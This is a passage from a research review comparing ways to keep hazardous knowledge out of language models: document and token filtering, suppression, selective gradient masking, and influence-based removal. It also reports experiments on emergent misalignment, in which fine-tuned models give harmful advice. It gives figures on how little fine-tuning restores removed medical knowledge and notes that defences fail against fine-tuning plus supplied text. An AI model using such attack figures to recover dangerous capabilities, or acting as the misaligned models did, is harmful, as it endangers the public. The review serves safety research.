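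| Method | Rise in loss on medical questions | Rise in loss on biology questions | Rise in loss on general questions | Medical tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 million |
| Filter, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 0.15 million |
| Filter with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 2.09 million |

Suppression made recovering the knowledge take about 20 times as much fine-tuning, compared with 3 times in the smallest model, and it damaged the model's knowledge of biology less than unlearning did. But the fine-tuning still took only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of the number used in pretraining. If a medical paper has about 6,000 tokens, an attacker would need roughly 350 papers, or about 17 without suppression.

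Those numbers are much smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the tests measure different things. A model can lower its loss on medical papers by learning their style and common vocabulary, which takes little text, while WMDP questions require particular facts. The models in *DETER* were also much smaller. At the end of a longer attack, the largest suppressed model still scored lower on medical exam questions than the model with only a filter.

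Suppression could partly make up for documents that a filter or tracer misses. Glarou and Jaggi note that even selecting documents by influence only estimates what a model will learn from the remaining text. Suppression acts on the model itself, and its effects extended beyond the documents they used. It also makes classification errors more serious, because a harmless document in the suppression set is both removed from the training data and used to train the model against its contents.

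### What harmless text the filters removed

O'Brien and colleagues looked at random samples of the later-stage documents that the weak filter deleted. These documents had contained at least two listed terms and then failed the classifier's check. The samples include:

- a review of whether infections play a role in Crohn's disease
- a study of small RNA molecules in patients with hepatitis B
- a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave of Covid-19
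- a Wikipedia article about a 2020 college basketball tournament that organizers cancelled because of the pandemic
- a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering
- a set of French translation exercises, one of which mentions drought monitoring

Covid-19 was a frequent source of mistakes, even though the researchers had told the language model that built the keyword list to leave out words the pandemic had made common. The classifier may have mislabeled translation exercises because it was trained only on English.

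The classifier cleared many of the forum posts that the keyword list had flagged, but it agreed with the list on most of the scientific papers. It could usually recognize that a page had nothing to do with biology. Separating harmless biomedical research from research close to a hazard is harder, and the keyword list doesn't help much because its terms include "bioinformatics", "memory b cells" and "immunosuppressive therapies". The strong filter deletes any paper that contains two terms from the list. Rathi and Radford also cite earlier evidence that document filters remove too much good data, because unwanted words often appear in otherwise harmless documents.

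### Why benchmarks show little benign loss

The strong and weak filters each removed about one web document in twelve, but general scores barely changed. One reason is that the filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once, so they saw as much text as before, with less variety.

Repetition makes hazardous facts hard to remove, but it also protects harmless ones. In the toy model of repetition, deleting a tenth of the 200 documents lowers the chance of learning the fact only from 99.997% to 99.990%. A harmless fact is at risk when it appears in only a few documents and the filter deletes all of them. Many detailed findings in biomedical papers are probably at risk in this way, and general benchmarks rarely test knowledge of them.

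Three of the four general tests barely cover science. PIQA tests common sense about physical objects, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, and LAMBADA tests whether it can predict the last word of a passage. MMLU covers medicine, but only as a small part of a broad average. If a filter lowered accuracy by five points in five of MMLU's 57 subjects, the average would fall by less than half a point.

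Changes that small are hard to tell from noise in these experiments. The weak filter's average was 1.8 points above the baseline's, almost entirely because of a seven-point rise on LAMBADA. The unfiltered model's LAMBADA score fell from 63% to 47% during the later stage of training, so the test is very sensitive to the mix of training text. The strong filter's MMLU score was 1.7 points below the baseline's, which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge as a slight regression. But at the end of the web-text stage, the strongly filtered model had been 0.7 points ahead.

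The models may also have been too weak to reveal the loss. The baseline scored 45% on MMLU, and filtering can't remove expert virology that a model wouldn't have learned from the full corpus. Larger models learn more from specialist papers. In the protein experiments, larger filtered models fell further behind on the removed subject, and the same could happen with harmless expertise on topics a filter covers.

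Biology and chemistry face most of this risk because they share vocabulary, methods and often whole papers with the hazardous material. Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering mainly lowered their models' scores on these two subjects. At their chosen threshold, they saw no significant drop on any harmless test, including MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues also describe their filters' effects on general scores, which include high-school and college biology, as minor. Both results concern knowledge at about university-course level, which many documents repeat.

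*DETER* provides the clearest evidence of damage to a neighbouring subject that the researchers wanted to keep. With only the 20% filter, the largest model's loss on biology questions rose by about a third as much as its loss on medical questions, while its loss on general questions hardly changed. The rise in biology loss was similar at all four model sizes. In the smallest models, filtering raised the loss on biology abstracts 1.3 to 1.4 times as much as the loss on medical papers. This ratio is imprecise because the two sets of text differ, and the filter was much broader than the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

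Tracing could therefore improve on topic filters most in expert biology and chemistry, where it might keep the review of Crohn's disease and delete only papers that teach a listed fact. That gain would hardly show up on the general benchmarks used in these experiments. Measuring it would require questions about specialist but harmless findings, especially findings that only a few papers report. Better classifiers could provide some of the same benefit, and O'Brien and colleagues consider improving them a tractable engineering problem.

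### Hazardous text in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues measured how well filtered models can use hazardous information in the prompt. They used 1,000 new multiple-choice questions, which a language model wrote from the abstracts of papers in the WMDP collection. The filtered models did little better than chance without the abstracts, but nearly matched the baseline's score when the prompt included the relevant abstract. The researchers suggest that the best performance may require both the supplied text and some knowledge of the subject.

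This limit matters more as models gain search tools and can find documents. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could use the same search tool without the model, so the model may add little. But it could still help someone understand a technical paper they couldn't follow alone.

Combining defences helps only partly. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when the prompt included the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

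The same limit can be useful for a closed model, because a developer could keep dual-use knowledge out of the weights and store it in a separate database that the model could consult only for trusted users. Legitimate researchers would then keep access to much of what the filter removed.

Removing facts by tracing would have the same weakness, probably to a greater degree. A model trained without the traced facts would keep most of the expert knowledge around them, so it should be better than a topic-filtered model at understanding and applying a document that contains a missing fact. In the simplest case, a user could restore the fact by typing one sentence into the prompt.

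## Retraining tests that remove passages instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or delete a whole page, even if only one paragraph is about the unwanted subject. Fact tracing could be more precise, but a developer might get much of that precision by removing smaller pieces of text. Rathi and Radford tested this by filtering individual tokens by subject, without tracing facts.

They trained models on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, with medicine as the forget set and biology as the nearest subject to keep. Their definition of medicine included symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology, but left out public health, psychiatry and non-medical genetics. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the pages as medical, but only about half the tokens on those pages were medical. Medical text also appeared on many of the other pages, and only about 23%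 of all pages had no medical tokens. A document filter therefore deletes a lot of non-medical text and still leaves some medical text behind.

### How the token filter works

Labelled documents are easy to find, but few datasets mark which words in a document are medical. Rathi and Radford produced their own labels in four steps.

1. Find medical features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable theme. The researchers took an existing one for Google's Gemma 2 9B. Other language models described each feature and picked out the medical ones, which left 600 after the researchers dropped unreliable descriptions.
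2. Label a sample of tokens. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded to it very strongly, at four standard deviations above the average. The label then spread to adjacent tokens that activated any medical feature, so that it could cover the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.
3. Train a small classifier. Running Gemma over the whole corpus would take too much compute, so the researchers trained a cheaper classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens.
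4. Score the corpus. The classifier gives every token a probability of being medical, and the filter acts on those above a threshold.

The classifier has to read the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. It combines two small language models, one reading forwards and the other backwards. A version with 61 million parameters in each model had an F1 score of 0.880 on web pages. ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters, scored 0.812.

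The researchers compared two ways of filtering a medical token. With loss masking, the model still reads the token, but its prediction of that token doesn't count toward the training loss. In the sentence "The nurse removed the catheter and went home", the model can use "catheter" to predict "went home", but it isn't trained to predict "catheter". With replacement, the model sees a placeholder instead of the token. Masking keeps sentences coherent, but the model may still learn something about medical words from the text around them. Replacement prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

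### Token filtering against document filtering

In the fairest comparison, which used models with 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford varied the thresholds of both classifiers so that each filter removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They trained a model at each setting and measured its loss on medical and biology papers. For the same rise in medical loss, token filtering consistently raised biology loss less than document filtering did. Filtering tokens instead of documents therefore improved precision without any tracing.

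For larger models, the researchers report compute slowdown, which is the compute used to train a filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. For example, if a filtered model needs 1,000 units of compute to reach a medical loss of 3.5 and an unfiltered model needs 10, the slowdown is 100-fold.

At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering slowed the learning of medicine about 30-fold, measured in compute, and replacing tokens slowed it more than 7,000-fold. Both filters became more effective as the models grew. Training text grew in proportion to model size, so compute grew with the square of the number of parameters. By that rule, the document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the token-filtered model about as well as one with 22 million.

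The 7,000-fold figure is a rough estimate, because the smallest model in the main series had 61 million parameters and the calculation presumably extends the unfiltered curve to models smaller than those the researchers trained. Measuring loss also favors token filters, which work by giving the model no practice at predicting medical words. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this problem for loss masking, and they also tested the largest models on questions.

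Both the token-filtered and document-filtered models scored close to chance on multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. These scores therefore provide little evidence about the effect of removing tokens instead of whole documents, although the token-filtered models did somewhat worse on the US questions. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no noticeable effect on more distant subjects.

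The difference was clearer on open-ended questions. Token filtering made answers to common health questions at least ten times less likely to be correct, while document filtering had a milder effect. When asked how adults get botulism, the document-filtered model gave a muddled answer that still mentioned contaminated food. The model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

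Token filtering also made it easier to train a model to refuse health questions. After training to decline health questions and answer ordinary ones, the model with replaced tokens declined health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and rarely declined ordinary ones. The document-filtered model declined both at similar rates. But small token-filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer might struggle to teach such a model different rules for different parts of a removed subject.

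Filtering has to start early. When the researchers waited until 40% of the way through training, the filter became about ten times less effective. This result counts against a possible shortcut in tracing, in which a developer would first train on unfiltered text, then use the partly trained model to trace hazardous facts and filter only the remaining text.

### A second comparison on medicine

Glarou and Jaggi trained models with the replacement version of token filtering as a comparison for their suppression method. The table gives the rise in loss on exam-style questions compared with an unfiltered model. The last column is the amount of medical text needed to undo the token filter divided by the amount needed to undo the document filter.

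| Parameters | Document filter, medicine | Document filter, biology | Token filter, medicine | Token filter, biology | Fine-tuning needed to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 0.49 | 2.39 | 0.80 | 1.26 times |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 0.30 | 2.47 | 0.61 | 1.51 times |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 0.40 | 2.61 | 0.72 | 1.50 times |
| 1.03 billion | 1.27 | 0.44 | 3.04 | 1.01 | 2.16 times |

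The token filter did about twice as much damage as the document filter to both medicine and biology, so by these numbers it was stronger but no more selective. These results don't contradict Rathi and Radford's, because Glarou and Jaggi did not adjust the two filters to do equal damage to medicine. A document filter strict enough to damage medicine as much as the token filter did might have damaged biology even more. The token filter also removed less text, 15% of tokens compared with 20%, except in the largest models, where both filters removed 20%.

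The two papers disagree about how much harder it is to undo a token filter than a document filter. Going by Rathi and Radford's figures for their 1.8-billion-parameter models, undoing token replacement took almost nine times as much medical text as undoing document filtering, whereas Glarou and Jaggi found that it took about twice as much at 1.03 billion. The difference in model size may explain part of this gap. The protection is weak in absolute terms. The largest token-filtered model in *DETER* needed only 230,000 tokens, or roughly 40 papers of 6,000 tokens each, to match the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers. Its performance on exam questions recovered more slowly, and by the end of a longer attack it was level with the suppressed model.

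### What label errors do

Rathi and Radford's final token classifier had a lower F1 score than the document classifier (0.894 versus 0.941), but it made the better filter. The scores are for different tasks, and recognizing a medical page is easier than marking exactly which words on it are medical. A mistake about one token also does much less harm than a mistake about a whole page. Among token classifiers that each removed exactly 20% of the corpus, those with better detection scores generally made better filters.

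To measure the effect of errors, the researchers randomly reversed some of the classifier's decisions. The classifier already disagreed with the feature-based labels on 11% of tokens. Reversing 10% of its decisions raises the error rate to

0.89 × 0.10 + 0.11 × 0.90 = 18.8%

Small increases above 11% made filtering much less effective, though further increases did less harm. Real errors could be worse than random ones at the same rate, because a classifier that misses one explanation of a fact will probably miss similar ones.

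A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold, which removes nearly all the unwanted text along with a lot of harmless text. The toy model of repetition, in which each document has a 5% chance of teaching a fact, shows why this can work. Suppose a medical fact and a harmless fact each appear in 200 documents, and the filter removes 99% of medical text and half of everything else. The medical fact would remain in 2 documents, giving the model a 10% chance of learning it, while the harmless fact would remain in 100, giving the model a 99.4% chance.

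Larger models need fewer examples to learn something, so they can recover more of the harmless knowledge from what remains. In models with up to 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford found that, with enough scale, stricter filters came closer to the ideal of high loss on medical text and low loss elsewhere. But at any given size, stricter filters made the models worse at everything else. The harm would probably be greatest for rare knowledge. In the toy model, if a harmless fact appears in only four documents, removing two of them lowers the chance of learning it from 19% to 10%.

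Token classifiers also worked well even with crude training labels. Rathi and Radford trained some on labels for whole sentences or documents, which a developer could produce more easily for a hazardous subject, and the resulting filters were only slightly worse. A large token classifier trained on the output of a much weaker one outperformed the weaker one, but a large document classifier trained the same way did not.

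### Whether larger models could learn from what slips through

Rathi and Radford worry that filtering could become less effective in very large models. A model that can learn biology from half the usual text might also learn a dangerous capability from the few samples a filter misses, or from examples it finds with a search tool.

The experiments so far show the opposite trend. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that filtering had a greater effect on the removed subjects in larger models. They suggest that small models mostly learn general patterns of language, available in any text, while larger models learn more specialist content, which filtering removes.

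But developers now train models far larger than 5 billion parameters. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same is true of hazardous knowledge, larger corpora will need more accurate filters. A filter that misses 1% of hazardous documents leaves 10 of 1,000, but 1,000 of 100,000. The open questions listed by Casper and colleagues include how much data it takes to teach a dangerous capability and how that amount changes with scale.

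### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues tried to make missed text less harmful. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking, steers what the model learns about the hazardous subject into a small part of the network that the developer later deletes. It is a form of gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024 to control which parameters each piece of text can change.

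In each layer of the largest model tested, which had 254 million parameters, 1 of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units were set aside. Training treats text in one of three ways, depending on its label.

- Text labelled as hazardous passes through the whole network, but updates only the set-aside part.
- Text confidently labelled as harmless passes through the network with the set-aside part switched off, so the rest learns to work without it.
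- Unlabelled text trains the whole network in the usual way.

After training, the developer sets every parameter in the set-aside part to zero.

The method depends on unlabelled hazardous text mostly changing the set-aside part of the network, which happens once that part has learned the subject from labelled text. Shilov and colleagues checked this by computing gradients for unlabelled text in a trained model. Text on the unwanted subject produced much larger relative changes in the set-aside part than in the rest of the network. Deleting that part therefore also removes much of what the model learned from unlabelled hazardous text.

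They first tested the method on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the 64-million-parameter model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. Shilov and colleagues call the ratio of these two numbers leakage:

965,000 / 144,000,000 = 0.7%

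A data filter that missed the same text would have a leakage of 100%, since the model would train on all of it normally. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% even with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models. But the method made the model learn English more slowly. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the finished model was about as good at English as a model trained on filtered data was 80% of the way through training.

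A test on English Wikipedia was more realistic than the test with two languages, which are unusually easy to keep apart because they share few words. The researchers trained the 254-million-parameter model to remove biology, using Wikipedia's own automatic topic labels. For comparison, a weak filter deleted articles labelled as biology, and a strict filter also deleted medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table shows how much less compute an unfiltered model would have needed to reach the same loss.

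| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

A figure of 95% corresponds to a 20-fold compute slowdown, and 99% to a 100-fold slowdown. The negative numbers mean the filtered models did better than the unfiltered one on general knowledge, because they were trained on a larger amount of general text with the same compute.

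Selective Gradient Masking removed more biology than the strict filter and did less damage to neighbouring subjects. The weak filter did far less damage than either, so the choice depends on how much the last few percent of removal matters. Shilov and colleagues also found that, throughout training, their method had a higher biology loss than both filters at any given loss on the neighbouring subjects. But it was no harder to undo than strict filtering. Both models needed 92 million tokens of biology text to match the unfiltered model, compared with 85 million for the weak filter and 13 million for a standard unlearning method.

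The researchers also varied the two kinds of labelling error in the bilingual test. Their method removed more Spanish than filtering did unless the labels caught every Spanish story, and it generally did worse on English. They describe the results as a proof of concept because the models were small, the subjects were harmless, and the tests measured only loss.

Roland and colleagues tested a similar method on larger models. They added a separate module to the network for each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, so that a developer could switch a module on for trusted users. With complete labels, one model with removable modules performed about as well as five separately trained filtered models. With half the labels missing, the 800-million-parameter model with its modules switched off did as well on the removed subjects as an unfiltered model 60% of the way through training.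 A filtered model did as well as one 85% of the way through. The modules therefore worked better than filtering when labels were missing, but the slowdowns were only 1.7-fold and 1.2-fold respectively, so neither method removed much of the knowledge.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since applied gradient routing to models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. Those experiments added removable parts to models that were already pretrained, so they don't show how well the technique removes knowledge from a pretraining corpus at that scale.

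### Selection by subject and selection by influence

Rathi and Radford took the idea of filtering tokens from research on influence functions, which had found that some tokens in a document affect a model much more than others. They used a classifier to identify tokens about medicine, as a proxy for tokens that make the model better at medicine, and did not measure any token's influence. They note that the classifier could miss some influential tokens, and suggest filtering by influence as a possible next step.

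Given their results, tracing now has to outperform a token filter that removes the same amount of hazardous knowledge, as well as a document filter.

It is unclear whether removing smaller pieces of text has the same benefits when the target is a single fact. Medicine makes up a large share of the corpus, so a filter can miss many medical tokens and still leave a model poor at the subject. But a single fact may depend on a few words that are hard to identify. A developer could replace "USA" in a novelist's biography to hide the fact that Carleton College is in the USA, but the model might still infer the country from a mention of Minnesota.

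Removing passages could help most where removing whole documents would discard a lot of unrelated text. Kandpal and colleagues removed 30% of C4, and deleting only the sentences around each answer would have kept most of that text. However, no one has shown that the model would then fail to learn the facts.

Gradient routing might also help with the low recall of tracing methods. Roland and colleagues describe work by Ghosal and colleagues that isolates many individual facts in removable parameters, though at only one model size. If what the model learns from unlabelled statements of a fact is also stored in those parameters, a developer would need to find only some of the documents that teach it. The leakage results for Spanish suggest that this can work for a whole language, but the removable parameters would have much less text to specialize on for a single fact.

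## Retraining tests that remove the most influential data

Several teams have removed training data based on its estimated influence and then retrained the model, mostly to reduce bad behaviour such as toxic language or harmful advice. Their experiments test whether choosing documents to delete by their estimated effect on a model works better than choosing them by their content.

### Toxic text in a pretraining corpus

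Coalson and colleagues began with ordinary influence scores. They trained Pythia-160M, a small open model, on a billion tokens of web text. Their query was the average gradient of many toxic sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a public test set. They then scored every training document with EK-FAC, deleted the highest scorers and retrained the model from scratch.

Deleting up to 10% of the documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half of them lowered it by 33%, but the model also became worse at ordinary English. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by 21%, and its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by 13%.

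A simple classifier did better on the same model and corpus. Coalson and colleagues used clean text to replace every document that scored above 0.25 out of 1 on Detoxify, a toxicity classifier. They then generated 25 continuations of each test prompt and averaged the highest toxicity score for each prompt. The average fell by 39%, from 0.557 to 0.339, and perplexity did not rise. Replacing documents that contained words from a banned list reduced the average by 26%. The researchers also used Detoxify to score the finished models' output, which favoured the classifier filter, although they had used it to pick the toxic queries for the influence scores as well.

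Matlin and colleagues think the scores failed because each one covered a whole document. It mixed the effects of common words such as "the", stray high-scoring tokens in harmless text, and toxic passages. Coalson and colleagues' improved method, IF-Guide, separates these effects in four steps.

1. Subtract harmless queries. It computes the average gradient of non-toxic sentences and subtracts it from the toxic average. Whatever the two kinds of sentence share, such as common words and punctuation, largely cancels out.
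2. Score tokens. It gives each token its own score, so that one toxic sentence doesn't condemn a long document.
3. Look for clusters. It marks the top 1% of tokens and ranks documents by how many marked tokens they contain and how high those tokens score. Working down the ranking, it selects the marked tokens and their immediate neighbours until it reaches 2% of the corpus.
4. Penalize the selected tokens. The model still reads them, but training pushes it to consider them less likely.

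If p is the probability that the model gives to each token, the training loss becomes

loss = −(sum of log p over ordinary tokens) + (sum of log p over selected tokens)

This resembles the suppression steps that Glarou and Jaggi later used on medical text. Coalson and colleagues chose a penalty because a model can still learn toxic language from any text that deletion misses.

The table shows the results for a model with 1 billion parameters. A different classifier measured subtle toxicity, such as stereotypes expressed in polite language.

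| Method | Toxicity | Subtle toxicity | Perplexity | Last-word accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.585 | 0.548 | 18.7 | 50.9% |
| Banned words | 0.458 | 0.450 | 18.5 | 49.8% |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.375 | 0.404 | 18.6 | 49.1% |
| IF-Guide | 0.118 | 0.245 | 22.2 | 46.4% |

IF-Guide lowered toxicity by 80%, compared with 36% for the classifier. It also raised perplexity by 19%, while the filters left it almost unchanged. Coalson and colleagues expect this increase to shrink with larger training sets. When they applied IF-Guide while fine-tuning pretrained models, toxicity fell by similar amounts and perplexity rose by no more than 0.5%.

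IF-Guide's lead over the classifier was no larger on subtle toxicity, which it lowered by 55%, compared with 26% for the classifier. This result doesn't support the argument that influence scores might catch harmful text that a classifier doesn't recognize.

These results also don't show that influence explains IF-Guide's lead. IF-Guide selected tokens and penalized them, whereas the filters removed whole documents. A fairer test would apply the same penalty to 2% of the corpus chosen by a token classifier, but Coalson and colleagues didn't run one. When both approaches removed whole documents, the classifier did better. Selecting tokens and penalizing them could explain much of IF-Guide's success, since Rathi and Radford improved on document filtering without using influence, and Glarou and Jaggi found that suppression adds a lot to a filter.

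### Harmful advice mixed with ordinary chat

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad advice can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is convenient for testing data removal methods because the experimenters know which training examples are bad.

In 2026, a team fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 ordinary chat examples. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 18.72% of the time. For each method tested, the researchers then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked as most responsible for those answers and repeated the fine-tuning without them.

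| Selection method | Harmful examples removed | Harmless examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Change in activations | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Language model reading the text | 5,837 | 163 | 0% |

The probe is a small classifier that takes as input a model's internal activations on an example. The researchers trained it on synthetic responses with and without the unwanted behaviour. The method based on changes in activations compares how fine-tuning changed the model's activations on each example with how it changed them on the test questions.

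Removing the examples EK-FAC chose worked barely better than removing examples at random. After retraining, 12.15% of answers were misaligned with EK-FAC's choices removed, compared with 13.94% with random examples removed. Each rate comes from 800 answers, so the difference is about one standard error. The language model read every example and found 97% of the harmful ones, and retraining without the examples it chose eliminated the misaligned answers. But this was the most expensive method when the team traced five behaviours, and EK-FAC was the second most expensive.

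The number of harmful examples removed doesn't fully explain the results. The activation method removed 191 fewer harmful examples than EK-FAC, but the model retrained without them gave half as many misaligned answers, so the method may have found more influential examples.

The same methods failed on broader behaviours, such as telling upset users that their feelings are valid or presenting both sides of a question. The team fine-tuned OLMo 3 on about 25,000 examples from the model's own instruction data, then removed the 10% or 25% of examples ranked as most responsible for each behaviour and retrained. In general, none of the methods, including a language model that read the text, clearly beat random removal.

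Unlike the other behaviours, refusal of dangerous requests became less common when the team removed the examples that the methods linked to it, and it returned when they added some of those examples to a training set of coding problems. Most of the other behaviours appeared even when the team trained on coding problems alone. Removing the bold markers from training examples did not reduce the use of bold text, though an informal replication suggested that it helps if the right examples are changed.

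The team's best guess is that OLMo 3 learned most of these behaviours before fine-tuning. Mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, had already included instructions and worked reasoning, and almost any fine-tuning data may be enough to bring out the habits of a chat assistant. To check this, the researchers gave the mid-trained model the beginning of an assistant's answer and let it continue. It showed most of the behaviours without any fine-tuning.

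Commenters objected that these experiments concern fine-tuning and provide little evidence about filtering pretraining data, and the researchers agreed. When a developer filters text before pretraining, the model has no knowledge from an earlier stage, so the failures on broad habits are weak evidence against removing facts from a pretraining corpus. The financial advice test is more relevant because it compares ways of finding bad examples when those examples clearly cause the problem.

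### Influence against moderation classifiers

Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, report better results for influence-based removal. They added either 97 harmful exchanges from the ToxicChat collection or 65 from XSTest to about 42,000 harmless ones. After fine-tuning two models on the mixture, they removed the 100 examples that each method ranked as most harmful, fine-tuned again, and measured how often harmful prompts produced unsafe answers. WildGuard and Llama Guard are language models that other teams trained to recognize unsafe text.

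| Model and source | No removal | Llama Guard | WildGuard | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ToxicChat | 93% | 90% | 90% | 87% |
| Llama 3 8B, XSTest | 50% | 50% | 15% | 5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ToxicChat | 90% | 90% | 80% | 67% |
| Gemma 2 9B, XSTest | 100% | 30% | 20% | 15% |

The influence method did best in all four comparisons, but the tests used only 30 prompts for ToxicChat and 20 for XSTest. It beat WildGuard by one, two, four and one prompts. On the Llama model with ToxicChat, no method helped much.

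WildGuard found 89% of the XSTest examples in its top 100, compared with 80% to 86% for influence. Pan and colleagues argue that XSTest is close to the explicit harms that WildGuard learned to recognize. On ToxicChat, influence found slightly more than half of the harmful examples and WildGuard found 47%.

On the Llama model with XSTest, Llama Guard found as many of the harmful examples as the influence scores did. But the retrained model gave unsafe answers to ten of the 20 prompts when Llama Guard chose which data to remove, and to one when the influence scores did. Random variation between training runs could explain some of this gap. Any remaining gap would mean that the influence scores had picked the harmful examples with the greatest effect on the model.

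The influence method also needed help from a classifier. Tracing the model's long, unsafe answers worked poorly because most of the words in them were harmless and obscured the signal. Pan and colleagues therefore used Llama Guard to screen the training data, had people check the candidates (fewer than 200), and used the confirmed examples as the query. The influence method then found other examples that had a similar effect on the model. A developer could combine the two methods in the same way to find hazardous text, starting with a few documents that experts have confirmed are hazardous.

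In a second experiment, Pan and colleagues used harmful examples that did not look harmful. They added 150 biographies with gender-biased occupation labels to 10,000 ordinary ones. Most moderation classifiers don't cover this kind of bias. Ranking by influence put 41% to 45% of the biased biographies in the top 100, which had room for at most 67% of them. A general text-similarity model found 33%.

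Bias was measured as the difference between the shares of male and female physicians that a model correctly identified as physicians. For Gemma, removing the 100 most influential examples reduced the gap from 8 percentage points to 2, the same as in a model trained without biased data. For Llama, it reduced the gap only from 16 points to 14. Removing the examples selected using the text-similarity model increased Llama's gap to 28 points, perhaps because many of them were useful examples of correct labels.

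### Ranking examples that are all harmful

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether some harmful examples do more damage than others. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and it then gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. For each test, they removed a fifth of the examples and repeated the training 12 times with different random seeds and data orders.

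Removing a random fifth hardly changed the rate. Removing the fifth with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. Removing the examples that WildGuard rated most harmful made no significant difference, and removing those it rated least harmful raised the rate only to about 47%. Influence scores also separated the extremes better than WildGuard did on bad advice about cars and education.

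All the training examples were harmful, so WildGuard had little basis for telling them apart. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, WildGuard separated them almost perfectly. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen bad example above a randomly chosen good one, was 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. Filtering this mixed data with WildGuard changed the rate of misaligned answers about as much as filtering with influence scores.

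A drop from 45% to 40% is small for a developer who wants to remove the harm. WildGuard classified every example as unsafe, so the developer could delete the whole set instead. Ranking by influence becomes useful when some of the harmful data is valuable enough that the developer wants to keep as much as possible, as is often the case with dual-use science.

Paulo and colleagues also found that training on a random 5% of the bad advice, or about 295 examples, produced at least as much misalignment as training on all of it. A removal method with 95% recall could therefore fail to reduce the misalignment. The same problem arises with facts that a corpus repeats many times.

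A small stand-in model may also be unreliable for choosing what to delete, because influence scores can differ widely between models. Correlations between different models' scores were mostly between 0.3 and 0.6 for the advice about cars, and sometimes negative for career and education advice. Two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Removing examples chosen using another model's scores was also usually less effective than using OLMo's own scores. The toxic tokens that Coalson and colleagues selected transferred well between models, but scores for individual facts may not.

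### Tracing a concept instead of an output

Influence scores often favour text that shares words with the query. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by changing only the query in the influence calculation. They found a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait, such as being "evil", and estimated how much each training example strengthened the model's activity along that direction.

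They also derived a much faster approximation. Leaving out the curvature correction and simplifying the gradients gives a score that needs only the model's activations for the training example. In its simplest form, which Kowal and colleagues call a vector filter, the score is

score(d) = v · a(d)

where v is the direction for the trait and a(d) is the list of activations that document d produces. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for ordinary influence functions. Although the formula comes from influence functions, the vector filter in effect classifies examples by content. It scores what the model represents as it reads the text and doesn't estimate how the text would change the model.

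Kowal and colleagues tested these methods on four data sets, each half harmful and half harmless. The harmful halves contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure computer code or mistakes in school mathematics. On all four, after retraining, Concept Influence changed the models' behaviour more predictably than ordinary influence functions did. The fast methods also beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice. But on the mathematics data, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, which don't resemble evil statements even if training on thousands of them affects a model's behaviour.

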